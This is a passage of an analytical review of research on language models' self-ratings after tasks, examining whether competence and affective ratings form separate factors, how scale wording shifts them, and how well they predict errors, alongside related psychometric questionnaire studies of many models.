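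A positive loading for effort may also be correct, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues meant to ask about the effort a model chooses to invest. Expecting a negative loading makes sense mainly for the effort a task demands.

### What the published factor analysis leaves out

Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not report in their text how strongly the two factors correlated. If the correlation were high in GPT, for example, GPT would be much more like the one-factor models than the table above suggests. They also give no eigenvalues or measure of how well the factors fit the data.

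The paper also doesn't report an analysis within single tasks. This matters because the models' average ratings differed a lot between tasks, especially for effort. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ranked the tasks by each model's average effort rating and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W was .83 for standard tasks and .81 for hard ones. For the other six ratings, it was between .39 and .58.

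All twelve models gave similar ratings of which tasks take effort. They also tended to report more effort and less confidence on tasks that require slow, deliberate reasoning than on tasks that people can do quickly by intuition. These differences between tasks contribute to a competence factor, but it would take an analysis within tasks to show how much of the factor they explain.

Prompt length does not explain the competence factor. On the standard tasks, models tended to report more effort and less ability for longer prompts, with average correlations of .29 and −.17. But prompt length alone would produce a correlation of only about −.05 between effort and ability (the product of the two), which is much too small to account for a factor.

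### Changing the scale and separating the questions

According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), most tests of stated confidence use a single prompt and so assume that the wording doesn't matter. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this assumption in two ways, with GPT, Claude, LLaMA 70B and the reasoning version of Qwen 30B. They sorted standard tasks into five clusters with similar ratings and accuracy, and used one task from each.

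For the first test, they replaced the numbers with ten phrases from "not at all" to "completely" and then converted the phrases back to numbers from 1 to 10. For the second, they kept the original scale but asked for only one rating in each reply.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which can be written as

agreement = V(questions) / (V(questions) + V(forms) + V(rest))

V(questions) is how much a rating truly varies from question to question. V(forms) is the variance from one version of the form producing higher numbers overall, and V(rest) is all other disagreement. Agreement is 1 if the model gives identical ratings on both versions. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if all the ratings on one version are, say, two points higher.

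| Rating | Agreement between numbers and phrases | Agreement between rating one aspect and rating all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | .78 to .95 | .90 to .96 |
| Effort | .78 to .89 | .91 to .94 |
| Ability | .86 to .95 | .88 to .97 |
| Understanding | .72 to .95 | .88 to .95 |
| Pleasantness | .69 to .78 | .75 to .95 |
| Goal | .62 to .83 | .82 to .86 |
| Self-esteem | .55 to .61 | .90 to .96 |

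Each range gives the lowest and highest values among the four models. Random ratings would have an agreement near zero, so these results show that the models did not fill in the form at random.

The self-esteem rating barely changed when the pleasantness question was left out (right-hand column). It should have changed if a model rated its self-esteem high only because it had just rated the task as pleasant in the same reply. The instructions for these shorter replies also don't ask for a description of feelings, so the description probably had little effect on the ratings.

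Even so, Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not run a factor analysis on the separate replies. Correlating a self-esteem rating from one reply with a pleasantness rating from another would have prevented one rating from influencing the next. They also left out the smallest models, whose ratings most needed checking.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues write that the ratings "remain invariant" when the scale changes, but the left-hand column shows that this is too strong for self-esteem. Random variation can't explain the low figures, because self-esteem agreed at .90 or above when only the number of questions changed, so the change of scale must have lowered agreement. Averaged over the four models, agreement was about .34 lower in the left-hand column than in the right-hand one for self-esteem, .16 lower for pleasantness and .11 lower for goals. For the four competence ratings, the difference was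 between .02 and .09.

### Could the scales have created the split?

The published prompt may explain why the affective ratings were more sensitive. The phrases left the competence scales much as they were but removed the negative side of the affective ones, which changed their meaning. A task with no effect on self-esteem belongs in the middle of the original scale and at the bottom of the new one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not discuss this difference, so this explanation is an analysis of their prompt, not one of their findings.

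Ratings that never vary cannot correlate, so the scales can create a factor only if the model uses them differently from one reply to the next.

Suppose a model answers as if it had no feelings in half of its replies, giving 5 for all three affective ratings, and as if it had feelings in the other half, giving 8 for all three. The affective ratings would correlate perfectly with one another. If the way the model answered were unrelated to the task's difficulty, they would not correlate with the competence ratings. Factor analysis would then find a clean affective factor, but it would reflect only whether the model answered as if it had feelings.

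This model would also roughly match the observed pattern in the consistency tests. Suppose that on the new scale it answers "not at all", which converts to a 1, wherever it had given a 5, and still gives the equivalent of an 8 in the other replies. By the formula above, agreement between the two scales would be about .57, within the observed range of .55 to .61 for self-esteem. If it accepted the premise on the same questions each time, agreement between rating one aspect and rating all seven would be perfect.

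The match is suggestive for self-esteem but weaker for pleasantness and goals, where agreement was higher. The results rule out a more extreme version, in which a model always answers the affective questions neutrally. Such a model's ratings would drop from about 5.5 to 1 when the scale changed, and agreement could be no higher than about .09, even if the ratings also varied by a point or so from question to question.

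Two other findings from Bhattacharyya and colleagues fit the idea that models often choose the middle of the affective scales. Ratings of pleasantness and self-esteem were frequently near the middle whether the answer was right or wrong. Larger models also reported lower self-esteem. On standard tasks, the correlation between size and average self-esteem rating was −.54, the strongest for any rating. If larger models are more likely to answer that a task had no effect on their self-esteem, this would lower their average and could help separate their affective ratings from the rest. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn against reading much into the self-esteem result, partly because models of different sizes may interpret the question differently. *Probable but Not Valid*, which compares models with human survey respondents, also found that most models chose the midpoint clearly more often than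 people did.

The meaning of a scale's low end affects newer models' ratings too. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026), five models scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on sixteen different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points or whether it included negative numbers, shifted the scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and changed the category of about 20 percent of the texts.

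Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive to changes in the scale. The toxicity scale runs from none to a lot, while the other two run between opposites, much like the competence and affective scales. When the toxicity scale included negative numbers, the models seemed to treat the midpoint, 0, as "not toxic" and placed many more texts in the top category. People also respond to such changes. Jo and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which survey respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, because the negative numbers suggested the opposite of the quality being rated.

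But Jo and colleagues asked models to score other people's texts, and they measured shifts in the scores, not changes in how several ratings correlate. Their study shows that models react to the type of scale, but not that the reaction is strong enough to create a factor.

The open-ended descriptions of feelings could help show whether the affective factor comes from the model accepting or rejecting the premise that it has feelings. A researcher could separate the replies that deny having feelings from those that describe some, and run the factor analysis on each group. If the affective factor disappeared within both groups, accepting or rejecting the premise would be the likely cause. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no factor analysis of the replies with phrases, which would be the more direct test.

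### The choice of questions

The goal question also resembles the pleasantness question because its wording gives it a negative side. Bhattacharyya and colleagues justify including it by citing relevance, which in appraisal theory means whether a situation matters to a person's goals. But they asked whether the task helped or hindered those goals. Failing an exam, for example, is highly relevant to a student's goals but hinders them. A question about relevance would run from "not at all" to "very much", with no negative side, so it might not load on the same factor as pleasantness.

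Bhattacharyya and colleagues started with two groups of questions and found the same two groups in the answers. This was a real test, because the ratings could have grouped differently, and in the one-factor models they did. But a factor can appear only if there are enough questions about it. They note that they left out some aspects of appraisal, namely fairness, novelty and responsibility for the outcome. With several questions about responsibility, for instance, the same models might have shown three factors.

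The competence questions are also similar in meaning, so habits of language alone could make their ratings correlate. Having the model fill in the same form about a student's answers could test whether the factors depend on the model's own work. If the same two factors appeared, they would probably reflect how people talk about tasks in general.

### No repeat on newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study on newer models, so it is unknown whether the two factors have become clearer, merged or split further as models have improved.

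The closest later work is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which analyses a general questionnaire instead of ratings given after a task. It began with 240 questions and found five factors, none of which separates competence from feeling. The factors were almost the same in separate analyses of each half of the data, with congruence coefficients of at least .957, and mostly stable when the researchers left out one developer's models at a time.

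Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no comparable check on their factors, although they had thousands of questions per model and could easily have split the data. Even stable factors would not settle the objection about scales. In the 25-model study, the researchers also measured each characteristic in two ways, by asking about it directly and by describing a scenario. The two methods ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07.

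## Whether the two groups of ratings predict errors differently

Factor analysis uses only the ratings, so it cannot show that a factor measures anything beyond a habit of answering. One can test for this by checking whether the factors relate differently to something other than the ratings. For example, if two factors in a survey of salespeople represent skill and mood, skill should predict sales better than mood does. For language models, the obvious measure to use is whether the answer the model rated was correct.

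Testing whether the ratings predict errors can support the competence factor more than the affective one. The way a model habitually uses rating scales could make its competence ratings rise and fall together, but it wouldn't make them fall when an answer is wrong. If the affective ratings don't predict errors, they may reflect a separate attitude to the task, or only whether the model accepted the premise that it has feelings.

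### Competence ratings predict errors better overall

Bhattacharyya and colleagues mainly used AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher rating than a random wrong one. Suppose a model rates its two right answers 9 and 7, and its two wrong answers 8 and 5. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is .75. Random ratings give .5 on average, and ratings that place every right answer above every wrong one give 1. Only the order of the ratings matters, so overstating them all by the same amount doesn't change the AUROC.

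Ability and reverse-scored effort were usually the best predictors. In the commercial models, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points on standard tasks and 6.7 on hard ones. In the open models, the gains were 8.4 and 8.9 points. The gains could not have been negative, because confidence was one of the seven candidates for best rating.

The affective ratings predicted errors less well than the competence ratings, with AUROCs below .65 in the larger models. They did better in the smaller models. This fits the factor analysis, because if all seven ratings form one factor, pleasantness should predict errors about as well as ability does.

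The researchers also measured what each rating adds to confidence. A logistic regression turns ratings into a probability that the answer is right, and McFadden's pseudo-R² measures how well these probabilities fit:

pseudo-R² = 1 − L(with ratings) / L(without ratings)

L is the logarithm of the probability that the regression assigns to the observed pattern of right and wrong answers. The pseudo-R² is 0 if the ratings don't help and 1 if they perfectly predict which answers are right, but .2 already counts as an excellent fit. In the open models, adding effort ratings to confidence raised the pseudo-R² by as much as .11 on standard tasks and .14 on hard ones. In the commercial models, the gains on standard tasks were less than .05, but Claude's ability rating added .115 on hard tasks. No affective rating added much by itself.

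Together, the other six ratings added up to .17. Because those six include three competence ratings (effort, ability and understanding), this result doesn't show that the affective ratings contribute anything, although Bhattacharyya and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. Comparing the four competence ratings with all seven would test this.

A plain average of the seven ratings predicted errors worse than confidence alone, with an AUROC .07 to .12 lower. If the seven were interchangeable measures of one quality, averaging them should have cancelled some of the noise and improved prediction.

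Effort was also the least over-optimistic rating. Reversed and rescaled to 0–1, effort exceeded accuracy on hard tasks by at most .28, and it was slightly below accuracy in Claude and one of the Qwen models. Confidence exceeded accuracy by more than reversed effort did in every model. But effort's reversed scale may explain part of the difference. A model that tends to give high numbers will look overconfident on the confidence scale and underconfident on the reversed effort scale, regardless of how well it can predict its errors.

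### The ratings in each group behave differently

The groups look less clear-cut in individual models. The table below gives each rating's resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different ratings. Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted the answers into bins by rating, calculated the accuracy in each bin, and took the variance of these accuracies, weighted by bin size. Resolution is 0 if every bin has the same accuracy and cannot exceed .25.

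| Rating (hard tasks) | GPT 5.2 mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Qwen 3 30B, instruct | Qwen 3 4B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | .070 | .054 | .055 | .034 |
| Understanding | .008 | .040 | .003 | .038 |
| Ability | .037 | .071 | .001 | .035 |
| Confidence | .043 | .045 | .000 | .032 |
| Pleasantness | .011 | .026 | .001 | .039 |
| Goal | .036 | .032 | .001 | .032 |
| Self-esteem | .011 | .039 | .004 | .033 |
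| *Number of factors* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Qwen 4B matches its factor analysis very well. It had one factor, and its seven ratings are about equally informative.

The two-factor models match less well. Claude's competence ratings are more informative on average, but its self-esteem rating is nearly as informative as its understanding rating. In GPT, understanding is the least informative of the seven ratings, and the goal rating is about as informative as the ability rating. In Qwen 30B, effort is the only useful rating. The other three competence ratings load on the same factor as effort but predict almost nothing about which answers are right. Some of this may be due to the method, since there are few bins to compare when ratings cluster on one or two numbers.

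GPT's goal rating also stands out when each task's average rating is compared with the model's accuracy on that task. On the hard tasks, accuracy correlated .72 with the goal rating, but −.13 with pleasantness and .34 with self-esteem. The pattern is similar for DeepSeek, with correlations of .64 for goals and −.46 for pleasantness. With only about a dozen hard tasks, a correlation must reach around .6 to be statistically significant, and both goal correlations do. This may be because the form doesn't define "goals". A model that takes its goal to be answering correctly would rate a task as helpful when it seems to have gone well, so the goal question would partly be a second confidence question.

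Among the competence ratings, effort was usually the best predictor of errors on tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence were best on recall tasks. On tests of factual knowledge, ability had an AUROC of .86, confidence .83 and effort .68. On tasks that require a procedure, such as debugging code, effort had an AUROC of .77 and confidence .68. This makes sense because a model can fail to recall a fact without making any effort, but a long attempt at a reasoning task is often a sign of trouble.

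Model size is another outside variable. On standard tasks, larger models gave higher ratings for understanding (correlation .52) and ability (.46), and lower ones for effort (−.45). Their self-esteem ratings were also clearly lower, while pleasantness (−.18) and goals (.13) barely changed. If these three affective ratings reflected a single affective variable, they should have changed in the same direction. However, these correlations are less certain than they seem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call all of them highly significant, including one of −.08 for confidence on hard tasks. A correlation that small can be highly significant only with well over a thousand observations, so they must have counted each answer as a separate observation, although there are only twelve models.

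### Telling hard tasks from easy ones

When questions from several tasks are pooled, a rating can reach a high AUROC just by differing between tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used five standard tasks and found that plain ability and effort ratings did about as well as, or better than, confidence from more elaborate prompts. Several AUROCs were close to .89. But the models' average accuracy on these tasks ranged from 4 percent, for the pronunciation of Japanese characters drawn in text symbols, to 89 percent, for cause and effect. With those averages, a rating that only ranked the five tasks correctly, and was the same for every question within a task, would have an AUROC of about .80.

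Prediction was much weaker within single tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues took the best of the seven ratings for each combination of model and task, and its AUROC averaged about .63 to .68 for most kinds of task. The average for recall was higher, at roughly .77, but still well below the .88 for pooled recall questions. Choosing the best of seven ratings also inflates these averages. With 100 questions, half answered correctly, the best of seven independent, uninformative ratings would have an AUROC of about .58 by chance.

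The competence ratings also predicted errors better in domains whose tasks varied more in difficulty (correlations of .47 to .54 between the spread of accuracy and AUROC). The correlations were weaker for the affective ratings (.15 to .31).

In an experiment on abstention, six models could decline to answer hard questions. In some conditions, they first had to rate their confidence, the effort they would need, their ability, or all three. Claude got 28.2 percent of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it correctly answered 32.2 percent of the questions it attempted. This rose to 35.2 percent after it rated its confidence, 39.4 percent after it rated effort, and 41.5 percent after all three ratings. DeepSeek improved from 38.2 percent to 53.4 percent after all three, but Gemini hardly improved. LLaMA 70B was worse at choosing which questions to answer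 when it rated effort than when it gave no rating.

Part of Claude's improvement came from skipping questions on a test it nearly always fails. After rating effort, it declined 67 percent of the exam-level mathematics questions, but its accuracy on the rest was 3.1 percent, no better than the 4.1 percent it had scored on all of them. It declined often on this hard test without picking out the questions it could solve. It chose better on factual questions, where it declined 61 percent and its accuracy rose from 22 to 50 percent. Most of that gain required no rating, since accuracy was already 44 percent when Claude could abstain without rating effort first.

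The experiment had no condition with affective ratings, so it doesn't show whether thinking about pleasantness would have helped less.

### How much of the difference is visible difficulty?

Questions within a task also differ in difficulty, and anyone who reads them can often see which are hard. To find out whether the ratings contain more than this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rate how hard each question would be for a language model. They then fitted this regression for each of the twelve models:

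P(right) = σ(a + b × difficulty + c × rating)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The test measures how much the pseudo-R² drops when the rating is left out. The researchers ran a similar test with prompt length in place of difficulty.

| Rating | Added on standard tasks, given prompt length | Added on standard tasks, given difficulty | Added on hard tasks, given prompt length | Added on hard tasks, given difficulty |
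|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | .097 | .008 | .095 | .009 |
| Ability | .065 | .008 | .078 | .011 |
| Confidence | .061 | .010 | .072 | .011 |
| Understanding | .045 | .005 | .063 | .008 |
| Pleasantness | .016 | .004 | .025 | .003 |
| Goal | .016 | .004 | .038 | .007 |
| Self-esteem | .014 | .005 | .031 | .005 |

After controlling for prompt length, a competence rating adds an average of .067 to the prediction of errors on standard tasks, and an affective rating adds .015. After controlling for difficulty, the averages are .008 and .004, and the gap between the groups shrinks from about .05 to .003.

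Bhattacharyya and colleagues emphasize that a signal remains. On standard tasks, all four competence ratings were still statistically significant predictors of errors in most of the models. Significance is easy to reach here, because with about 3,000 questions per model an addition of around .001 is enough. The result was less consistent on hard tasks, where effort was significant in only six of the twelve models once the researchers controlled for how hard each question would be for a college graduate. Ability was the only competence rating that stayed significant in most models under every difficulty control, and the goal rating, from the affective group, did too.

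The size of the drop favours the other interpretation, that the competence ratings predict errors mostly because they track how hard a question looks. They contain little other information about errors, and the affective ratings contain nearly as much of it.

The control for difficulty may remove too much or too little. Claude Opus 4.7 may have partly worked out the answers before rating the questions, so its ratings could reflect more than visible difficulty. Controlling for them would then also remove some real self-knowledge. When the only control was difficulty for a college graduate, effort still added .020 on standard tasks, and the affective ratings each added less than .007. One model's ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty, so some of the remaining signal may be difficulty that the control missed.

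Larger models reported less effort on the same questions, so reported effort cannot depend on the question alone. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use this as another argument against visible difficulty, but a difference between models' average ratings doesn't help predict which questions any one model will get wrong.

### Does a model know more than an observer?

A better test is whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's errors on a broad exam. Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did. In another comparison, the two models predicted either model's errors about equally well. If each model had private knowledge of its own answers, it should have predicted its own errors better than the other model did. But a model trained to predict errors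 may use different information than a model that is simply asked for a rating.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports evidence that some of the difficulty is specific to each model, and that a model's stated confidence misses part of it. The researchers estimated a model's confidence from its record on earlier questions. Across all questions, the AUROC of this estimate was .08 higher than that of stated confidence. It was still .05 higher when they compared right and wrong answers only among equally difficult questions, meaning those that the same share of three other models had solved. Another model's record did not give the same information.

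Stated confidence may still reflect something besides difficulty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that it helped explain when models abstained, even after controlling for question difficulty and for confidence based on the models' probabilities. But stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than those probabilities did.

Nobody appears to have compared all seven ratings on equally difficult questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues have the data to do so, because they could measure a question's difficulty for one model by how many of the other eleven got it wrong. If effort and ability still predicted errors better than pleasantness on such questions, visible difficulty could not fully explain the difference.

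### Screening ratings before factor analysis

Some ratings may contain no information about errors. Psychologists who use long clinical questionnaires first check for people who answer "true" to everything or deny every problem, and do not interpret their other scores. In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli (2026) applied this idea to twenty language models. After each answer, the model had to decide whether to keep or withdraw it. Cacioli reported that in four of the twenty models, these decisions carried little or no usable information about which answers were right.

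That result has not held up. In November, Cacioli's *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) replaced the earlier paper and corrected errors in the scoring. One model now fails the screening, four have inconclusive results and fifteen pass. The most striking original finding was that DeepSeek-R1 tended to withdraw right answers and keep wrong ones, with a correlation of −.80 between keeping an answer and its being right. This finding arose because the software had recorded the model's refusals to answer 71 questions as confident mistakes.

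The screening uses three main indices.

| Index | What it measures | Warning level | Pattern it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers that the model kept | .95 or more | Keeping nearly everything |
| Fp | Share of right answers that the model withdrew | .50 or more | Withdrawing too much |
| RBS | Withdrawal rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones | Above 0 | Withdrawing the wrong answers less often than the right ones |

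A model that keeps 80 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones has an L of .40, an Fp of .20 and an RBS of .20 − .60 = −.40. For a yes-or-no decision like this one, AUROC is (1 − RBS) / 2, which is .70 here. An AUROC of .5 can come from a model that keeps everything, withdraws everything or decides at random, and L and Fp help to tell these cases apart.

A model that keeps a random 80 percent of its answers stays below the warning levels for L and Fp and has an RBS near zero. The corrected screening therefore passes a model only if its RBS is reliably below zero. In simulations, this change cut the share of such models that passed from about half to 2 or 3 percent.

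DeepSeek-R1 still fails, but for a different reason. It withdrew 95 percent of its right answers, so its decisions are useless as a filter. It made only six errors on the 452 questions in the main analysis, too few to show whether it withdrew wrong answers more readily than right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but its verdict is undecided because the screening requires at least 35 errors to classify a model as keeping everything. Even among the models that passed, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right was only .10 to .32. Cacioli also settled some of the rules using the same data, and only six of the twenty verdicts were reliably the same when he used half the questions.

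Another difficulty with numerical ratings is that the researcher has to decide where high confidence begins. On a scale from 0 to 100, most models failed when the threshold was 50, because nearly all their ratings were above it, but most passed when it was 90 or 95.

Screening should come before factor analysis because a rating can have a high loading and still be uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an extreme case, in which Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7 percent of questions, with an AUROC of .554. In a factor analysis, the few remaining questions would largely determine how confidence correlates with everything else. Qwen 30B instruct had two clear factors, but its confidence, ability and understanding ratings had almost no resolution on hard tasks. Without the check against right and wrong answers, its first factor would look like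 good evidence of self-knowledge.

A pleasantness rating may be sound even if it doesn't predict errors, since a model can find a task pleasant and still get it wrong. Researchers can instead check whether affective ratings vary enough to analyse. An earlier version of the screening, set out in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), rejects a confidence signal that takes fewer than three different values or falls on one side of the midpoint more than 95 percent of the time. The three-value requirement would suit affective ratings too, but the midpoint rule would be unsuitable because it would reject the ratings of a model that finds nearly every task mildly pleasant, even if they varied from 6 to 10.

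## What questionnaires given to many models show

Bhattacharyya and colleagues' factors describe how one model's ratings vary from question to question. Other researchers have given many models general questionnaires with statements such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort". In these studies, each row of data usually represents one model, so the factors describe differences between models.

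If competence and feeling were separate in such data, some models would describe themselves as able and unfeeling, others as able and emotional, and so on. None of the researchers below set out to test this, and some of their questionnaires leave out feeling. Their results are more informative about what else could make a model's answers rise and fall together.

### Human factors are hard to find in models

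Early studies looked for the factors that psychologists find in people. Sühr and colleagues first measured how much respondents tend to agree with a question whatever it says. They flipped the scores on reversed questions, then subtracted the average of those scores from the average on ordinary questions, such as those about being extraverted. Someone who answers consistently gets about 0, and a program that always strongly agrees gets 4. The average among about a million people was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of them, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. When the models then answered a second personality test as 100 different characters, no model's answers showed the five factors found in people.

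*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) treated each of about 400 replies from the same model as a separate respondent and compared them with 365 people on a test of six personality traits. The expected six-factor model fitted the human answers only moderately. For GPT-3.5 it gave correlations above 1 between factors, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 the calculation never reached a solution. On a second test, about traits such as cruelty and entitlement, each model's answers to different questions had too little in common for factor analysis. A newer version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some questions every time, so the researchers left it out.

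Newer studies that treat each model as one respondent also fail to find the human factors. The earlier studies used old models, and their characters and repeated replies are arguably poor substitutes for separate respondents. The tendency to agree also persists. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras gave a standard personality test to 25 models available in early 2026. The gap between ordinary and reversed questions about extraversion was still about 0.6.

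Peereboom and colleagues suspected that models' answers might contain no meaningful structure. The newer studies, which use more models and more questions, do find a structure, but it differs from the one the questionnaires were designed to measure.

### One component behind 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on personality, emotion regulation, thinking style, values, mental health and well-being. The models saw one question at a time and replied to each with a single number.

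The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, a weighted sum of the answers based on that questionnaire's first factor or component. The first principal component of the 45 scores, the weighted sum that varied most between models, accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance. By the formula given earlier, the first component of 45 unrelated scores from 50 models would have an eigenvalue of about 3.8 and account for about 8 percent of the variance.

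Ignoring the sign, the component correlated most strongly with questionnaires about empathy (.95), mindfulness (.94), difficulty regulating emotions (.93) and giving answers that make one look good (.91). GPT-5.4 Pro scored lowest on it (−10.3), and Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, scored highest (8.1).

This result doesn't show that competence and feeling are one factor. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to a single score, which would have hidden any second factor within it. They also found a second component that explained 12.0 percent of the variance, more than chance would produce.

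### What the component measures

Plisiecki and colleagues think the component partly reflects experiential self-attribution, meaning how readily a model agrees with statements that attribute experiences to it. To test this, they also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. A model that denies having mental images can still report that most people have them. If models disagree on a question because some claim experiences and others don't, they should disagree less when they all describe a typical person. The researchers measured this with a ratio for each question:

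ratio = variance between models when answering normally / variance between models when simulating a human

The ratio was 13.5 for a statement about easily picturing a past scene. Many of the highest ratios were for statements about imagery, inner speech and empathy.

But simulating a human made the models more alike on almost every question. The variance on a typical question fell by about 61 percent, a ratio of 2.5. Some questions with little connection to feeling also had very high ratios, such as being curious about many things (18.0) and working until a task is finished (15.7).

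The researchers created a new score that gave more weight to questions with high ratios. Across the 50 models, this score correlated .86 with the component. Both scores come from the same answers, which makes the correlation less impressive.

In a more independent check, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated the meaning of 300 questions on six properties, including inner experience, observable behaviour and social desirability (how favourably agreeing would portray someone). Plisiecki and colleagues could calculate how strongly the models' answers correlated with the component for 289 of these questions. They then predicted these correlations from the six ratings.

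| Property of the question | Correlation with the link to the component | Effect after controlling for the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Inner experience | .23 | .23 |
| Social desirability | −.39 | −.41 |
| Pleasant rather than unpleasant content | −.32 | .03 |
| Observable behaviour | −.23 | −.09 |

Only the first two effects were statistically reliable after the controls. High-scoring models tend to agree with statements about inner experience and with unflattering statements, while low-scoring models tend to reject both. Social desirability has the larger effect, so it would be misleading to describe the component only as a willingness to claim experience. Together, the six properties explained 22 percent of the differences between questions.

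A general tendency to agree might explain part of the rest. Nearly every model agrees with flattering statements, so a model that agrees with everything stands out mainly on unflattering ones and on claims of human experience. This would produce much of the pattern in the table, and it would also fit Meyer and colleagues' results on other questionnaires. The student ratings can't rule out such a tendency, because it is a trait of the model and not of the question.

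The direction of the scales makes the pattern harder to interpret. Seven of the ten questions with the most negative links to the component come from the BIS/BAS questionnaire, which measures sensitivity to threat and reward. They include statements about being hurt by criticism and worrying about poor performance. The standard version uses 1 for "very true for me" and 4 for "very false for me". If Plisiecki and colleagues kept that order, a negative link means that high-scoring models agreed with these statements more, and the true effect of inner experience may be larger than the table shows. A tendency to agree can't fully explain the pattern, though, because high-scoring models were less likely to describe themselves as calm when things go wrong.

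Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that post-training may be responsible, since developers train models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. But they also point out that models from one developer can be far apart, as with GPT-5.4 at 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro at −10.3, so developers are probably not aiming for a particular position.

### Why affective ratings could be more exposed

Plisiecki and colleagues did not collect ratings of completed tasks, so any connection with the seven-question form is an inference from their instructions to the students. They told the students to rate statements about capability, such as "I can do what I want", low for inner experience and statements about a specific feeling high. By this standard, the pleasantness question is about experience, while the questions about understanding and ability are mostly about capability. Models that differ in how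 readily they claim experiences should therefore differ more in their affective ratings than in their competence ratings.

A model that gives socially desirable answers might rate both its skill at a task and its enjoyment of it highly, because both are flattering.

These are differences between models. An affective factor would appear within one model only if its readiness to claim experience changed between replies. Three questions happened to appear twice in the questionnaires with identical prompts, and the models gave exactly the same answer both times in 70.5 percent of cases. The remaining answers changed, so this readiness could change too, but the changes may be random, and random changes wouldn't produce a factor.

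### Claims of competence can depend on the same thing

Competence questions also have this problem. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which has ten statements about one's ability to cope and solve problems. Each statement gets a score from 1 to 4, so totals run from 10 to 40. The models filled in the scale with no prior task, and also after three maths problems, three common-sense questions or three summaries.

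The researchers repeated each condition three times, and 95 percent of the individual scores were identical in all three. But some models' total scores changed a good deal depending on the task they had just done.

| Model | No task | After maths | After common-sense questions | After summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
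| Qwen3 30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |

All ten models answered every maths and common-sense question correctly, so the differences in those columns cannot reflect success or failure. On the summaries, Grok 4 missed key details in two of the three despite the highest total. With so few tasks and errors, the study is a weak test of whether self-efficacy predicts performance, but it does show that models with identical results can describe their abilities very differently.

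The models' written explanations suggest why their scores differed. When given no task, Qwen3 30B chose the lowest score for every statement and wrote that "effort" doesn't apply to it. GPT-5 described effort as its capacity to process a problem and gave itself a higher score. Low-scoring models generally denied having intentions or coping abilities. Jackson and colleagues concluded that the scale mostly measures communication style.

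A model's readiness to describe itself in human terms can lower its competence scores as well as its affective ones. The risk is greatest for questions about effort and coping, because questions about whether a model understood something or got it right are easier to answer without claiming to be like a person. The self-efficacy scale has no separate questions about feeling, so these results can't show whether competence and affect would form separate factors.

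### Simulated students

One study covered both feeling and competence, but the models answered for imaginary students rather than for themselves. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025), five models each invented about 1,000 students, with names, ages and countries, and answered a 44-question survey for every student. The survey's five parts cover self-efficacy, test anxiety, intrinsic value (finding the subject interesting and important), study strategies and self-regulation. The factors therefore describe how answers correlate across the students a model invented.

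| Model | Factors kept by parallel analysis | Self-efficacy and test anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4 | One factor, with opposite signs |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | Separate factors, correlated −.58 |
| Mistral Large | 5 | No clear grouping |
| GPT-4o | 6 | No clear grouping |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 7 | No clear grouping |

Neither the survey's original five-factor structure nor a four-factor alternative from later human studies fitted any model's answers well. Vogelsmeier and colleagues nevertheless consider Gemini the most promising, followed by Claude. Of the five models, only these two treated reversed questions correctly. The clearest results conflict on whether confidence and anxiety are opposite ends of one factor or two related factors.

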